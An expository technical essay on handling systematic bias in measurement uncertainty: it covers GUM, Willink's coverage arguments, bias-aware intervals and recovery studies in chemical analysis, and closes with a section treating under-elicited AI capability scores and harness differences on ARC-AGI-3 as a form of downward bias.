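JCGM takes the first position in an annex of the GUM. In its example, a laboratory averages n observations q and calculates the result as α + βq̄, where α is a constant offset and β a scale factor. Both stay the same throughout the series, but JCGM gives each a probability distribution based on what the laboratory knew beforehand. The combined variance is then

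u² = u²(α) + q̄²·u²(β) + β²·s²/n,

where s is the standard deviation of the observations.

For example, let q̄ = 100, β = 1, s = 3 and n = 9, with standard uncertainties of 1 for the offset and 0.005 for the scale factor. The three terms are 1, 0.25 and 1, so u = 1.5. With 900 observations the last term almost disappears, but u falls only to 1.12. The formula correctly shows that averaging doesn't remove the fixed errors, although it treats their variances the same way as the variance of the random error.

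JCGM uses a bet to explain what the probability of a fixed quantity means. A rational person gives an event a probability of 0.5 if they are equally happy to win a small sum when it happens or when it doesn't. By the same reasoning, someone who believes that a 95 % interval contains the measurand should be willing to bet on it at odds of 19 to 1, even if nobody repeats the measurement.

JCGM applies the argument to what some critics call a "truly systematic effect", an unknown offset caused by a flaw in the principle of the method. Its example is a procedure that calculates a quantity from a power series whose higher terms are not known exactly. The missing part is the same every time, so repeating the measurement cannot provide a sample of different values. JCGM replies that a laboratory must have some reason to think that such an offset exists and is large enough to matter, and that this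 knowledge is enough to give the offset a distribution, "however simply constructed".

Bets on results from the same laboratory are not independent, because the results share one error, e, in the bias estimate. Suppose a customer bets at 19 to 1 on each of 100 results with U = 2.83. The expected number of misses is between four and five overall, but it is less than one if the bias estimate is exact and about twenty if the estimate is off by 2. A degree of belief can therefore be reasonable for each result separately and still be a poor guide to the whole series. To predict the series, the customer has to keep e as a shared quantity in the calculation.

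### Averaging over many laboratories

Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* (2013), wants the figure of 95 % to have a practical meaning for the person who receives the result. He thinks this requires a definition of success and failure, so he prefers classical statistics, in which a probability is the frequency of an outcome in many repetitions. But classical statisticians often assume that a systematic error has its worst value. To avoid this, Willink treats systematic errors as if they had come from probability distributions, an approach he calls "extended classical statistics".

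When the error is fixed, the repetitions that define coverage are independent measurement problems, not repeated measurements in one laboratory. Willink and White count successes this way in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, a working document from the 26th meeting of the BIPM's thermometry committee, the CCT (2012). One problem may be calibrating a thermometer and the next weighing a packet in another country, each with its own systematic error. About 95 % of the intervals should contain the value being measured.

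Willink and White find this idea in the report of the working group that wrote Recommendation INC-1. As they read it, the group regarded a systematic error as one member of a population of errors, whose distribution the experimenter must specify. The GUM instead assigns some distributions to the measurand or other unknown constants. In a simple problem such as subtracting a bias, both views give the same u_c and interval, but they differ in what would count as evidence against the method. If reference values later showed that only 80 % of the intervals from many laboratories had contained the value of the measurand, Willink and White would consider the method a failure, whereas a person's degree of belief could still have been reasonable at the time.

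The two views can also lead to different intervals. Willink and White consider the quantity X₁² + X₂², where both inputs have a true value of 10 and the laboratory measures each with a standard deviation of 3. Intervals from JCGM's Monte Carlo method contain the true value of the quantity less than 90 % of the time. If both inputs are truly zero and the laboratory is estimating the square root of the sum, the method's intervals never contain the true value, because an interval with equal tails can't include zero.

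*Interval estimations in metrology* (2014) calls such results a paradox and proposes a solution. A general reply is that an interval based on belief has the right success rate if the true values occur as often as the assumed distribution implies. In Willink and White's example, values very close to zero are extremely rare under that distribution. But manufacturers design radio components to reflect as little as possible, which makes such values common, so the reply doesn't help a laboratory that tests those components.

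Willink and White want an interval to contain the true value at least as often as stated and to be as narrow as possible, so containing it too often is also a fault. They quote the statistician Stevens, who wrote in 1950 that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated proportion of times".

In their own example of a decision, a manufacturer sells biscuits in packets labelled 200 g and rejects packets that weigh only slightly more, to allow for weighing errors. Suppose the random error of the balance and the estimate of its bias each have a standard uncertainty of 1 g. To limit the chance of accepting a packet of exactly 200 g to 5 %, the manufacturer sets the limit at 200 + 1.645√2, or 202.3 g. If the balance still reads 2 g too high after correction, such a packet passes 37 % of the time. If it still reads 2 g too low, hardly any pass, and the manufacturer gives away about 2 g more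 biscuit in every packet than an accurate balance would require. The average pass rate of about 5 % is useful to an inspector who visits hundreds of factories, but each manufacturer relies on one balance, whose remaining bias is fixed.

Average coverage also depends on the population of errors. If the errors left in the bias estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the average coverage of ±2.83 falls from 95 % to 88 %. If their standard deviation stays at 1 but their mean is 1 instead of 0, it falls to 90 %. Pavese doubted that errors average zero after correction, and a laboratory can't tell from its own results whether they do.

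The shape of the distribution matters less. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) calculates the lowest average coverage that any distribution of bias with a given mean square can produce. The paper deals with estimates of treatment effects, but its method also works here. If the root mean square of e is 1, the average coverage of ±2.83 is at least 93.3 %. The worst case is a population in which about 10 % of laboratories are off by 3.1 and the rest have no error. Increasing U to 3.26 would guarantee an average of 95 % whatever the shape.

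Willink suggests defining the standard uncertainty as the best estimate of the root-mean-square error of the measurement procedure. This is a useful answer to Colclough's objection that nobody has observed the distributions, because a laboratory that estimates this error correctly doesn't need the exact distribution, provided it accepts a slightly wider interval. But the laboratory still can't tell from this average whether its own error is large.

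### Coverage for every bias within a bound

Suppose the missing terms of JCGM's power series could change a result by up to 3 in either direction, and the random error has a standard uncertainty of 1. Under the usual GUM convention, the offset has a rectangular distribution between −3 and +3, with a standard uncertainty of 3/√3. So

u_c = √(1 + 3) = 2,

and the interval is y ± 4 for k = 2. If the rectangular distribution is right, this interval contains 97 % of the possible values. But if the offset is really +3, the interval covers the measurand only when the random error is between −7 and +1, which happens 84 % of the time.

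Coverage is at least 95 % when the offset is smaller than 2.36, but about a fifth of the permitted range lies beyond that value. A laboratory that used JCGM's Monte Carlo method to find the interval containing exactly 95 % of the distribution would report ±3.67, and that interval's coverage would be 75 % when the offset is at the bound.

To guarantee 95 % throughout the range, the laboratory can use Synek's formula with the bound B in place of the known bias:

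U = B + m·u = 3 + 1.645 = 4.645.

Here u is the standard uncertainty without the offset. The multiplier m comes from the same equation as for Ue, with B/u in place of r. If the offset is +3 or −3, the coverage is exactly 95 %. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) proves that the coverage is higher for any offset between these values.

With u = 1, the half-widths for other bounds are:

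| Bound B | GUM, rectangular distribution, k = 2 | Its coverage if the bias is at the bound | Half-width that guarantees 95 % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 93.8 % | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 90.4 % | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 85.4 % | 3.64 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 84.1 % | 4.64 |
| 5 | 6.11 | 86.7 % | 6.64 |
| 10 | 11.72 | 95.7 % | 11.64 |

The GUM interval's coverage is lowest when the bound B is 3u. It rises again for larger bounds, because multiplying the rectangular distribution's standard deviation by k = 2 gives 1.15B, which is more than the bound. With a single bounded bias, coverage therefore never falls below 84 %, a moderate loss for an interval that is up to 16 % narrower.

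If four independent biases each have a bound of ±3, the GUM gives U = 2√(1 + 4 × 3), or 7.2, while the half-width that guarantees 95 % coverage is 12 + 1.645, or 13.6. If all four biases are at +3, the GUM interval practically never covers the measurand. This case is very unlikely if the biases are independent and spread evenly between their limits, and a customer has to decide whether protection against it is worth an interval almost twice as wide.

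Economists use the same method under the name "bias-aware" intervals. In *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2020) estimate the effect of one variable while allowing for many others. Fully including the others can make the estimate very imprecise. Limiting their influence reduces the random error but introduces a bias. Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon calculate the largest possible size of this bias from an assumed bound on the other effects. The half-width of the interval is the standard deviation times a critical value, which is the same percentile of the folded normal distribution that gives Ue. For B/u = 3, the critical value is 4.645. Standard statistical software can calculate it as the square root of the same percentile of the non-central chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and non-centrality parameter 9.

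This critical value also allows a fair comparison between a biased and an unbiased method. Suppose one method has no bias and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a bias of at most 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The interval that guarantees 95 % coverage is ±3.92 for the unbiased method and only ±2.65 for the biased one. Armstrong and colleagues use the same trade-off between bias and standard deviation to choose the estimate with the shortest interval.

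In 2004, the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski derived the same equation for a quantity that data can only narrow down to a range. They distinguished an interval that covers the true value with 95 % probability from one that covers the whole range. For an offset of up to ±3, covering the true value requires ±4.645, and covering the whole range requires ±4.96 (3 + 1.96). Colclough's procedure gives the second interval, which is wider than necessary for covering only the true value, because a measurand can't be at both ends of the range at once.

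Some researchers choose the wider interval anyway. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) attributes the sharper critical value to a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Kolesár, but reports the bound plus 1.96 standard errors. Its intervals consist almost entirely of the allowance for bias, so the choice between 1.96 and 1.645 doesn't affect the conclusions. Coverage rounds to 100 % in every simulated design.

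An interval that is never wrong is inefficient by Stevens's standard. With an offset of up to ±3 and U = 4.645, coverage is 99.6 % if the offset is 2 and practically 100 % if it is zero. But Zou and Ding proved that no shorter symmetric interval meets the guarantee.

The half-width is also hard to use in later calculations. JCGM warns that an uncertainty based on the largest conceivable error has no clear meaning in the formula for combining variances. A laboratory that reports 4.645 should therefore state the bound of 3 and the random uncertainty of 1 separately. A user who averages ten results with the same offset can then reduce the random part and keep the bound, which gives ±(3 + 1.645/√10), or ±3.5.

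### One decision or many results

For a single decision with serious consequences, a coverage guarantee that holds for every bias within a bound is the best choice if the laboratory can justify the bound, because later successes cannot make up for the failure of a component that should not have passed. Suppose a stress must not exceed 100, and an instrument with an offset of at most ±3 and a random uncertainty of 1 reads 95.5. The component passes under the GUM's upper limit of 99.5 but is rejected under the guaranteed limit of 100.1. If the instrument reads 3 too low, the best estimate is 98.5 and there is a 6.7 % probability that the stress is above 100.

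The coverage guarantee holds only if the offset is within the assumed bound. If the offset is 5 instead of at most 3, the coverage of ±4.645 is 36 %. Armstrong and colleagues show that in their regressions the data can be used to detect a bound that is too small, but not to set a useful upper limit on it. Like Zou and Ding, they recommend also calculating the largest bound for which the conclusion still holds, which is 2.86 in the example.

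Sometimes nobody can justify a bound, as when an effect is poorly understood and the decision can't wait. A distribution based on degree of belief is then a reasonable basis for the decision, and the people responsible should see it as well as the interval. The distribution can't guarantee any success rate, because that rate depends on the unknown offset.

Average coverage suits routine results in which the systematic errors vary. An agency that collects measurements from hundreds of laboratories can expect about 95 % of the intervals to contain the true value if the laboratories have estimated their uncertainties well. Using the worst case for every laboratory would widen all the intervals to protect against errors that most laboratories don't have. But a customer who sends every sample to the same laboratory gets the same value of e in every result, so 95 % coverage may not hold for that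 customer's results.

A laboratory can offer such customers more protection by treating 1.96 standard uncertainties of its bias estimate as a bound. In the original example, this raises U from 2.83 to 1.96 + 1.645, or 3.60, which makes the interval 27 % wider. If 95 % of laboratories have errors within that bound, at least 95 % of laboratories have a success rate of 95 % or more.

Reducing the error itself is usually better. If the bias is stable and the laboratory averages twelve independent estimates of it, the standard uncertainty of the estimate falls from 1 to 0.29 and U falls to 2.08. A laboratory whose estimate is off by two standard uncertainties then has a success rate of 93 % instead of 80 %. The estimates are independent only if they share no source of error. Twelve comparisons with one reference standard all share the error in its certified value, so averaging them doesn't reduce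 that error.

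## Estimating a bias from reference materials and recovery studies

Every scheme for handling a known bias requires the laboratory to measure the bias δ and its standard uncertainty. According to *Analytical Bias*, results from different laboratories or methods often differ by far more than the uncertainties the laboratories report. Most of this variation does not appear when one laboratory repeats its own measurements, even over a long period.

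To find its bias, a laboratory has to measure something whose value it knows from another source. If it has already listed and evaluated every source of uncertainty, the comparison checks the list, and an unexpectedly large bias means something is missing. Many chemical laboratories have no such list. They use the comparison to calibrate the whole procedure and include the bias and its uncertainty directly in the uncertainty calculation.

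### Sources of reference values

A certified reference material has a certificate stating its composition and the uncertainty. These values are usually reliable, but the choice of materials is limited. According to the University of Tartu's *Uncertainty component accounting for systematic effects*, reference materials are often more homogeneous than real samples, which leads to optimistic estimates of the bias. In *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, Thompson, Ellison and colleagues give the example of food, which producers have to dry and grind to a fine powder to keep it stable and uniform. A method may extract more or less of a substance from this powder than from fresh food.

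A laboratory can also estimate bias by analysing a real sample with both its own method and a more accurate reference method. The estimate then applies to the kind of material the laboratory tests, but routine laboratories rarely have a suitable reference method.

In an interlaboratory comparison, many laboratories analyse portions of the same material. The reference value is usually the average of their results without the outliers. If 25 laboratories have a standard deviation of 10 %, the standard uncertainty of their average is 10/√25, or 2 %. This figure does not include errors that the participants share. If most of them extract only 90 % of the substance, their average is 10 % too low. A laboratory with the same loss would find no bias, while one that extracted everything would appear to read 11 % too high. Eurachem/CITAC therefore advise laboratories to check where the reference value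 comes from, especially if it is a consensus of the participants.

Spiking means adding a known amount of the substance to a real sample and measuring how much of it the method recovers. Any laboratory can do this with its own samples, but the added substance may not behave like the substance already there.

### Estimating an additive bias

Suppose a laboratory analyses a reference material n times and obtains a mean x̄ with a standard deviation s. The reference value is x_ref, with a standard uncertainty u_ref. The bias and its standard uncertainty are

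δ = x̄ − x_ref,

u_δ = √(s²/n + u_ref²).

In an example from Eurachem/CITAC, a laboratory measures orthophosphate in fresh water. The certificate of its reference material gives 2.24 ± 0.10 mg/L for k = 2, so u_ref is 0.05 mg/L. Twelve analyses have a mean of 2.31 mg/L and a standard deviation of 0.11 mg/L. This gives

δ = 2.31 − 2.24 = +0.07 mg/L,

u_δ = √(0.11²/12 + 0.05²) = 0.059 mg/L.

The certified value accounts for 71 % of the sum under the root, so more analyses would help little.

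The term s²/n is correct only if the errors of the twelve analyses are independent, so the laboratory should spread the analyses over different days. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.11 mg/L combines standard deviations of 0.05 mg/L within a day and 0.10 mg/L between days. If the laboratory made all twelve analyses on one day, it would observe only the within-day variation and calculate a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√12, or 0.014 mg/L, for the mean. The true figure would be 0.10 mg/L, because all twelve analyses would share that day's error.

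### Estimating a recovery

If the bias is proportional to the concentration, the laboratory calculates the recovery R instead and combines the relative uncertainties in quadrature:

R = x̄/x_ref,

u_R/R = √[(s/(x̄√n))² + (u_ref/x_ref)²].

For the same orthophosphate data, R is 2.31/2.24, or 1.031. The relative uncertainties are 1.4 % for the mean and 2.2 % for the certified value, which combine to 2.6 %, so u_R is 0.027.

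SUMU and the other schemes require the bias in the units of the result. For a reading y, the corrected value is y/R, so the bias is δ = y − y/R. A reading of 4.00 mg/L has a bias of 0.12 mg/L with a standard uncertainty of 0.10 mg/L, while a reading of 1.00 mg/L has a bias of 0.03 mg/L. Because the bias depends on the reading, the laboratory has to recalculate it for every result.

Using several materials does not always improve the estimate. Eurachem/CITAC add two more recoveries: 1.032 from a second certified material and 0.960 from an interlaboratory comparison sample. The mean of the three recoveries is 1.008, but its standard uncertainty is 0.037, larger than for the first material alone. The comparison sample causes the increase, because the laboratory analysed it only once and its reference value has an uncertainty of 6.5 %. Eurachem/CITAC mention a weighted mean as an alternative.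 Weighting each recovery by the inverse of its variance gives 1.028 with a standard uncertainty of 0.022.

### Additive or proportional?

The two models agree at the concentration of the reference material and diverge elsewhere:

| Reading, mg/L | Corrected for an additive bias of 0.07 | Corrected for a recovery of 1.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 10.00 | 9.93 | 9.70 |

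Eurachem bases the choice on whether the bias is constant or changes with concentration. The cause of the bias is often the best guide to which it is. Contamination from a reagent adds the same amount to every sample, so the bias is constant. An extraction that leaves behind a tenth of the substance, or a calibration solution that is 3 % too weak, produces a bias proportional to concentration.

If the cause of the bias is unknown, the laboratory needs reference materials at different concentrations to tell whether the bias is constant or proportional. The two certified orthophosphate materials have biases of 0.070 mg/L at 2.24 mg/L (3.1 %) and 0.032 mg/L at 1.00 mg/L (3.2 %). These data are as compatible with a constant bias as with a proportional one. The percentages are nearly equal, but the difference between the two biases is 0.038 mg/L with a standard uncertainty of 0.070 mg/L.

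Eurachem/CITAC assume that bias is proportional and consider this adequate in most cases. The choice of model hardly matters at low concentrations, where random error is usually large, and the models give similar results over a narrow range. *Validation of Analytical Methods*, by Boqué, Maroto and colleagues, also treats narrow and wide ranges separately, with recovery studies for the wide ones.

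Some losses fit neither model over the whole range. Thompson and colleagues describe a substance that sticks irreversibly to the surfaces of laboratory vessels until no free sites remain. If the surfaces hold the equivalent of 0.5 µg/L, the method detects nothing at that concentration, and recovery is 50 % at 1 µg/L, 95 % at 10 µg/L and 99.5 % at 100 µg/L. Dividing by the recovery measured at 10 µg/L would leave the result for a 1 µg/L sample almost 50 % too low, whereas adding 0.5 µg/L would correct the result for every sample in which the method detects the substance. When a laboratory can study only one concentration, Thompson and colleagues suggest a critical one, such as a legal limit.

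### Spiking and the native substance

Most real samples already contain some of the substance. The laboratory therefore analyses the sample before and after spiking, and the recovery is the increase divided by the amount added:

R = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)/x_add,

where x̄₀ and x̄₁ are the means before and after. If the amount added is known accurately, the standard uncertainty of R is approximately

u_R = √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)/x_add.

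Here s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the analyses before and after, and n₀ and n₁ are their numbers. Because the amount added is in the denominator, a small spike gives a poor estimate. Eurachem/CITAC compare two river water samples:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Before spiking, µg/L | 35.21 | 55.14 |
| Amount added, µg/L | 30.00 | 10.00 |
| After spiking, µg/L | 66.30 | 64.02 |
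| Recovery | 1.036 | 0.888 |
| Standard uncertainty of recovery | 0.015 | 0.20 |

The laboratory analysed sample A 16 times before spiking and 16 times after. It analysed sample B only once before and five times after, and the spike was less than a fifth of the amount of analyte already in the water. The mean recovery of the two samples is 0.962 with a standard uncertainty of 0.10, almost seven times the uncertainty for sample A alone.

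A spike recovery can be measured precisely and still be wrong for the analyte already in the sample. A pesticide that a plant absorbed while growing may bind firmly to its tissue and be harder to extract than a spike added an hour before the analysis. Suppose a sample contains 10 mg/kg, of which 2 mg/kg is too firmly bound for the method to extract. The method extracts 90 % of the other 8 mg/kg, so the result is 7.2 mg/kg. The spike recovery is also 90 %, because none of the spike is bound. Dividing the result by 0.9 gives 8.0 mg/kg, which is still 20 % too low. Repeating the spiking experiment would reduce the stated uncertainty but not this error.

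Isotope dilution uses a better substitute for the native substance, a version containing a different isotope, with almost the same chemical properties. It works only if the added and native forms mix completely. For traces of metal in organic matter, chemists can use strong reagents that destroy the sample and convert all the metal to the same simple ions, but the same treatment could destroy a pesticide. A laboratory that has to analyse many substances at once may instead add a single related compound, called an internal standard. Its chemistry differs from theirs, so the estimated recovery can be too high or too low.

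Thompson and colleagues see no valid way to correct for a bound part that the recovery experiment does not represent. A laboratory that knows or suspects such a part should state on the certificate that it has measured only the "available" substance.

### The significance test

Eurachem notes that an observed bias is usually not exactly zero. Even if the orthophosphate method had no bias, a study with u_δ = 0.059 mg/L would on average find one of about 0.05 mg/L in one direction or the other. Laboratories therefore commonly test whether the bias is significant before they correct it. They calculate

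|δ|/u_δ or |1 − R|/u_R

and compare it with a critical value from Student's t distribution, which is about 2 when there are more than ten measurements. For the orthophosphate data the ratio is 1.2 with either formula, so the bias is not significant. The laboratory then takes the recovery as 1 and does not correct its results.

The uncertainty of the recovery still has to go into u_c because, as Thompson and colleagues explain, the experiment could not have distinguished between recoveries close to 1 (in this case, from about 0.95 to 1.05). The laboratory should leave the term out only if its precision estimate already includes the variation in recovery.

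Including u_δ does not fully solve the problem, because the test often misses a real bias. If the orthophosphate method reads 0.07 mg/L too high, a study of this size has only a 21 % chance of finding a significant bias. For a 95 % chance, the bias would have to be 0.22 mg/L, almost 10 % of the certified value. A smaller study can miss an even larger bias, so a laboratory that does less work is more likely to conclude that its method is unbiased.

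In the river water samples, for example, the recovery of sample A differs from 1 by 2.4 standard uncertainties, which is significant. Averaging A with the poorly measured sample B reduces the difference to 0.4 standard uncertainties, so the bias no longer appears significant.

In *Should non-significant bias be included in the uncertainty budget?*, Maroto, Boqué and Riu (2002) used Monte Carlo methods to simulate tests of biased procedures and the results these procedures would later produce. They concluded that a laboratory should include a non-significant bias as a component of uncertainty when the uncertainty of the bias makes up at least 30 % of the overall uncertainty.

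Maroto, Boqué and colleagues (2003) simulated the estimation of recovery for a method with proportional bias, and the results that followed, in *Effect of non-significant proportional bias in the final measurement uncertainty*. They found that leaving out a non-significant bias could make the stated uncertainty too small when bias contributed more than 20 % of the overall uncertainty. The underestimation was especially large above 50 %.

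A simple calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose the true bias is 2u_δ, so the test misses it half the time. When this happens, the laboratory leaves its results uncorrected and reports y ± 2√(u² + u_δ²), where u is the random uncertainty. The coverage of these intervals is:

| Share of u_δ² in u_c² | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 % | 94 % |
| 20 % | 89 % |
| 50 % | 80 % |
| 80 % | 68 % |

A missed bias matters little when random error dominates. It matters most for precise methods and for averages of many readings, where the bias estimate is the main source of uncertainty.

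Adding the square of the observed bias under the square root, even though the bias is not significant, raises the average coverage in the 50 % case from 80 % to about 94 %. This supports the advice of Maroto and colleagues, but the interval is wider and remains centred on the uncorrected value.

A very large study has the opposite problem, because it can find a significant bias that is small enough to ignore.

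Some regulators set fixed limits for recovery instead of using a significance test. For official checks of pesticide residues in food, the European Union accepts methods with a mean recovery between 70 % and 120 %. Eurachem/CITAC point out that two acceptable methods can therefore give very different results if laboratories do not correct for recovery. For a sample that contains 1.0 mg/kg, one could give 0.7 mg/kg and the other 1.2 mg/kg.

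### Should the bias be measured in every run?

O'Donnell and Hibbert wanted laboratories to correct for the bias of each run. Kadis's objection in *Do we really need to account for run bias* concerned repeatability conditions, in which the same person repeats an analysis on the same day with the same equipment.

Kadis later set out the objection in full, starting from a model of a single result:

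x = µ + ε + δ_run + δ_lab + δ_meth.

Here µ is the true value and ε is the repeatability error. The other terms are the biases of the run, the laboratory and the method. Without a correction for the run, the variance of the result is

u² = σ_ε² + σ_run² + σ_lab² + u_b²,

where u_b is the standard uncertainty of the method bias. Subtracting the difference found on the reference material removes all three biases, but adds the errors of the comparison:

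u_corr² = 2σ_ε² + u_CRM² + u_matr².

The repeatability variance counts twice because the analysis of the reference material has its own random error. The other terms are the uncertainty of the certified value and the uncertainty from differences between the reference material and the sample. Kadis expected u_corr to be not much smaller than u.

Whether he is right depends mainly on u_matr. Suppose σ_ε, σ_run and σ_lab are all 1, and u_b and u_CRM are both 0.5. The uncorrected result then has a standard uncertainty of 1.80. Correction reduces it to 1.58 if u_matr is 0.5, but increases it to 2.12 if u_matr is 1.5. Analysing the reference material four times in each run would lower these figures to 1.32 and 1.94. Extra analyses easily reduce the random error added by the correction, but they do not reduce u_matr, which comes from differences between the reference material and the sample.

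Kadis also noted that whether a bias is significant can depend on which standard deviation the laboratory uses. If a single analysis of the reference material in this example is 2.5 too high, the difference is 2.2 standard uncertainties when the laboratory includes only repeatability and the uncertainty of the certified value. When it also includes the variation between runs, the difference falls to 1.7 standard uncertainties and is no longer significant. O'Donnell and Hibbert considered the smaller standard deviation correct because the larger one hides the bias. Kadis replied that a service laboratory needs results fit for their purpose, and has no reason to look for hidden errors if the overall uncertainty is small enough.

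O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007), in *Reply to “Do we really need to account for run bias”*, argued that it is valid to combine a properly determined repeatability standard deviation with the uncertainty of the bias estimate. They described the resulting uncertainty as realistic rather than "safe".

In *A study of the conditions of measurement required to evaluate bias*, O'Donnell and Hibbert (2013) used results from six rounds of an interlaboratory comparison in which participants measured creatinine in urine without knowing which samples were duplicates. They found that the bias in each run had one component from that run and another from the laboratory. They concluded that measuring only the laboratory's bias is not enough.

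The data support their claim that run bias exists, but Kadis had not denied this. His equation for the uncorrected result includes σ_run². The dispute is about whether a laboratory should correct for this variation or include it in the uncertainty.

The better choice depends partly on how the customer uses the results. Kadis wanted an uncertainty that allows comparison between different times, laboratories and methods, which is less useful to a customer whose samples are all in the same run. Eurachem/CITAC mention laboratories that monitor pharmaceuticals and validate the method on the day they use it. For these laboratories, that day's precision and mean recovery are the relevant values.

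Thompson and colleagues recommend a compromise for routine work. The laboratory estimates the recovery thoroughly when it validates the method, then analyses a control material in every run and plots the results on a control chart. As long as the results stay within the control limits, the original recovery still applies. If a result falls outside, the laboratory investigates and may reject the run. A single analysis of the control material can detect a large change, but it is often too imprecise for estimating a correction.

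### Transferring a bias to another material

Whatever its source of reference values, a laboratory usually applies the estimated bias to samples that were not in the study. Thompson and colleagues point out that this assumes, without proof, that the bias carries over from one sample to another, even when both are of the same kind, such as two bovine livers. Spiking every sample would avoid most of the problem but usually costs too much.

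The laboratory can test whether two materials have different recoveries. Eurachem/CITAC treat them as equivalent if

|R₁ − R₂| ≤ k√(u₁² + u₂²).

Suppose two materials have recoveries of 0.92 and 0.80, a difference of 0.12. If each recovery has a standard uncertainty of 0.03, the limit for k = 2 is 0.085, so the laboratory should not use one recovery for both materials. If the standard uncertainties are 0.07, the limit is 0.20 and the difference falls within it. As with the test for bias, an imprecise study is more likely to miss a real difference. For three or more materials, Eurachem/CITAC recommend a single chi-squared test, because repeated pairwise comparisons produce too many false positives.

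If recovery differs between types of material, the laboratory can use a separate value for each. Where this is impractical, it can use the mean recovery and include the variation between materials in the uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues suggest studying at least ten different materials and taking the standard deviation of their recoveries as the main part of u_R.

When a mean recovery is used to correct a new sample, the uncertainty should include the variation in recovery between materials as well as the uncertainty of the mean. Suppose ten materials have a mean recovery of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.06/√10, or 0.019, but the next sample's recovery may be well above or below the mean. The standard uncertainty for that sample is therefore 0.06√(1 + 1/10), or 0.063. If the measured value is 9.0 mg/kg, the corrected result is 10.0 mg/kg,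 and the recovery contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.7 mg/kg, compared with 0.2 mg/kg if only the uncertainty of the mean is included. The larger figure still applies only to materials like the ten in the study.

The variation between materials can also lead a laboratory to overlook a bias it could correct. Kadis gives an example from the measurement of pH, in which laboratories compare a secondary standard solution with a primary one. A small voltage arises where the two solutions meet and shifts the result. IUPAC guidance treated the shifts for different solutions as random errors within ±0.01, with a standard uncertainty of 0.006. But a laboratory knows which solutions it is comparing. For one common pair, phthalate and phosphate, five values of the shift obtained over nearly 30 years have a mean of 0.008 with a standard uncertainty of 0.001. Correcting for this shift would reduce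 the expanded uncertainty of the secondary standard from 0.015 to 0.006. Kadis warns that the data for other solutions may not yet be good enough for such a correction.

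## AI capability scores that read too low

An AI system's test score can be too low, much as a pesticide measurement is too low when the chemist leaves some of the pesticide behind in the sample. A language model's score depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, the amount of text it may produce while working, and the harness (or scaffold), which is the program that gives it the task and carries out its actions. If these do not bring out everything the system can do, the tester has under-elicited it. The elicitation gap, g, is the score under the best feasible elicitation minus the score obtained. In the notation used for other biases, δ = −g.

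*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes ways to bring measured scores closer to what a model can do. Testers can prompt the model to split a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or let copies of the model criticise each other. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

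### When the gap is a bias

If the measurand is the score under one particular test set-up, the gap is not a bias, because the set-up is part of the definition, just as the acid and extraction time are in soil tests where the procedure defines the result. The gap becomes a bias when someone uses that score to measure what the system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

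"What the system can do" also needs a definition, because the best feasible elicitation depends on who is trying and what resources they have. In an example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, the research organisation METR (2024) proposes a practical criterion: whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The criterion also has to fit the decision it informs. For example, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that define it) has to consider what strangers could achieve by training it further.

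Whether a capability score is too low can depend on whether the quantity being measured includes a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extends the time limits in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, by up to 32 times. Most of the difference between harnesses disappears with the longer limits, which suggests that the slower harness mainly needed more time. Its original score is correct for work under the original limit, but too low for what the system could do without one.

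If the measurand is the best feasible performance, g cannot be negative. No feasible set-up has a higher expected score than the best one, so using any other set-up can only bias the score downward.

Other errors can make a score too high. METR warns that its elicitation guidelines can lead to an overestimate if testers mistake real failures for technical faults and discount them. AI agents also tend to do better on software benchmarks than in messier real work, as METR noted when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A score can therefore overestimate or underestimate real-world performance, even though under-elicitation by itself only makes scores too low.

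### Gaps between harnesses

The largest recent example is the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human players. In September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so that they fit into its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

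| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 % | 98.6 % | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 % | 98.4 % | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 % | 99.9 % | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 % | 98.4 % | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 % | 98.0 % | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 % | 96.7 % | 61.5 |

The best scores are 62.7 % and 99.9 %, but they come from different effort levels. ARC Prize treats them as results for two separate questions. The first is how models compare under a common, minimal interface, and the second is how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The 62.7 % score has no elicitation bias as a result for the first question, but it is at least 37 points too low as a measure of what Astra can do in these games.

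Even within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, so a tester cannot assume that turning a setting up will close part of the gap.

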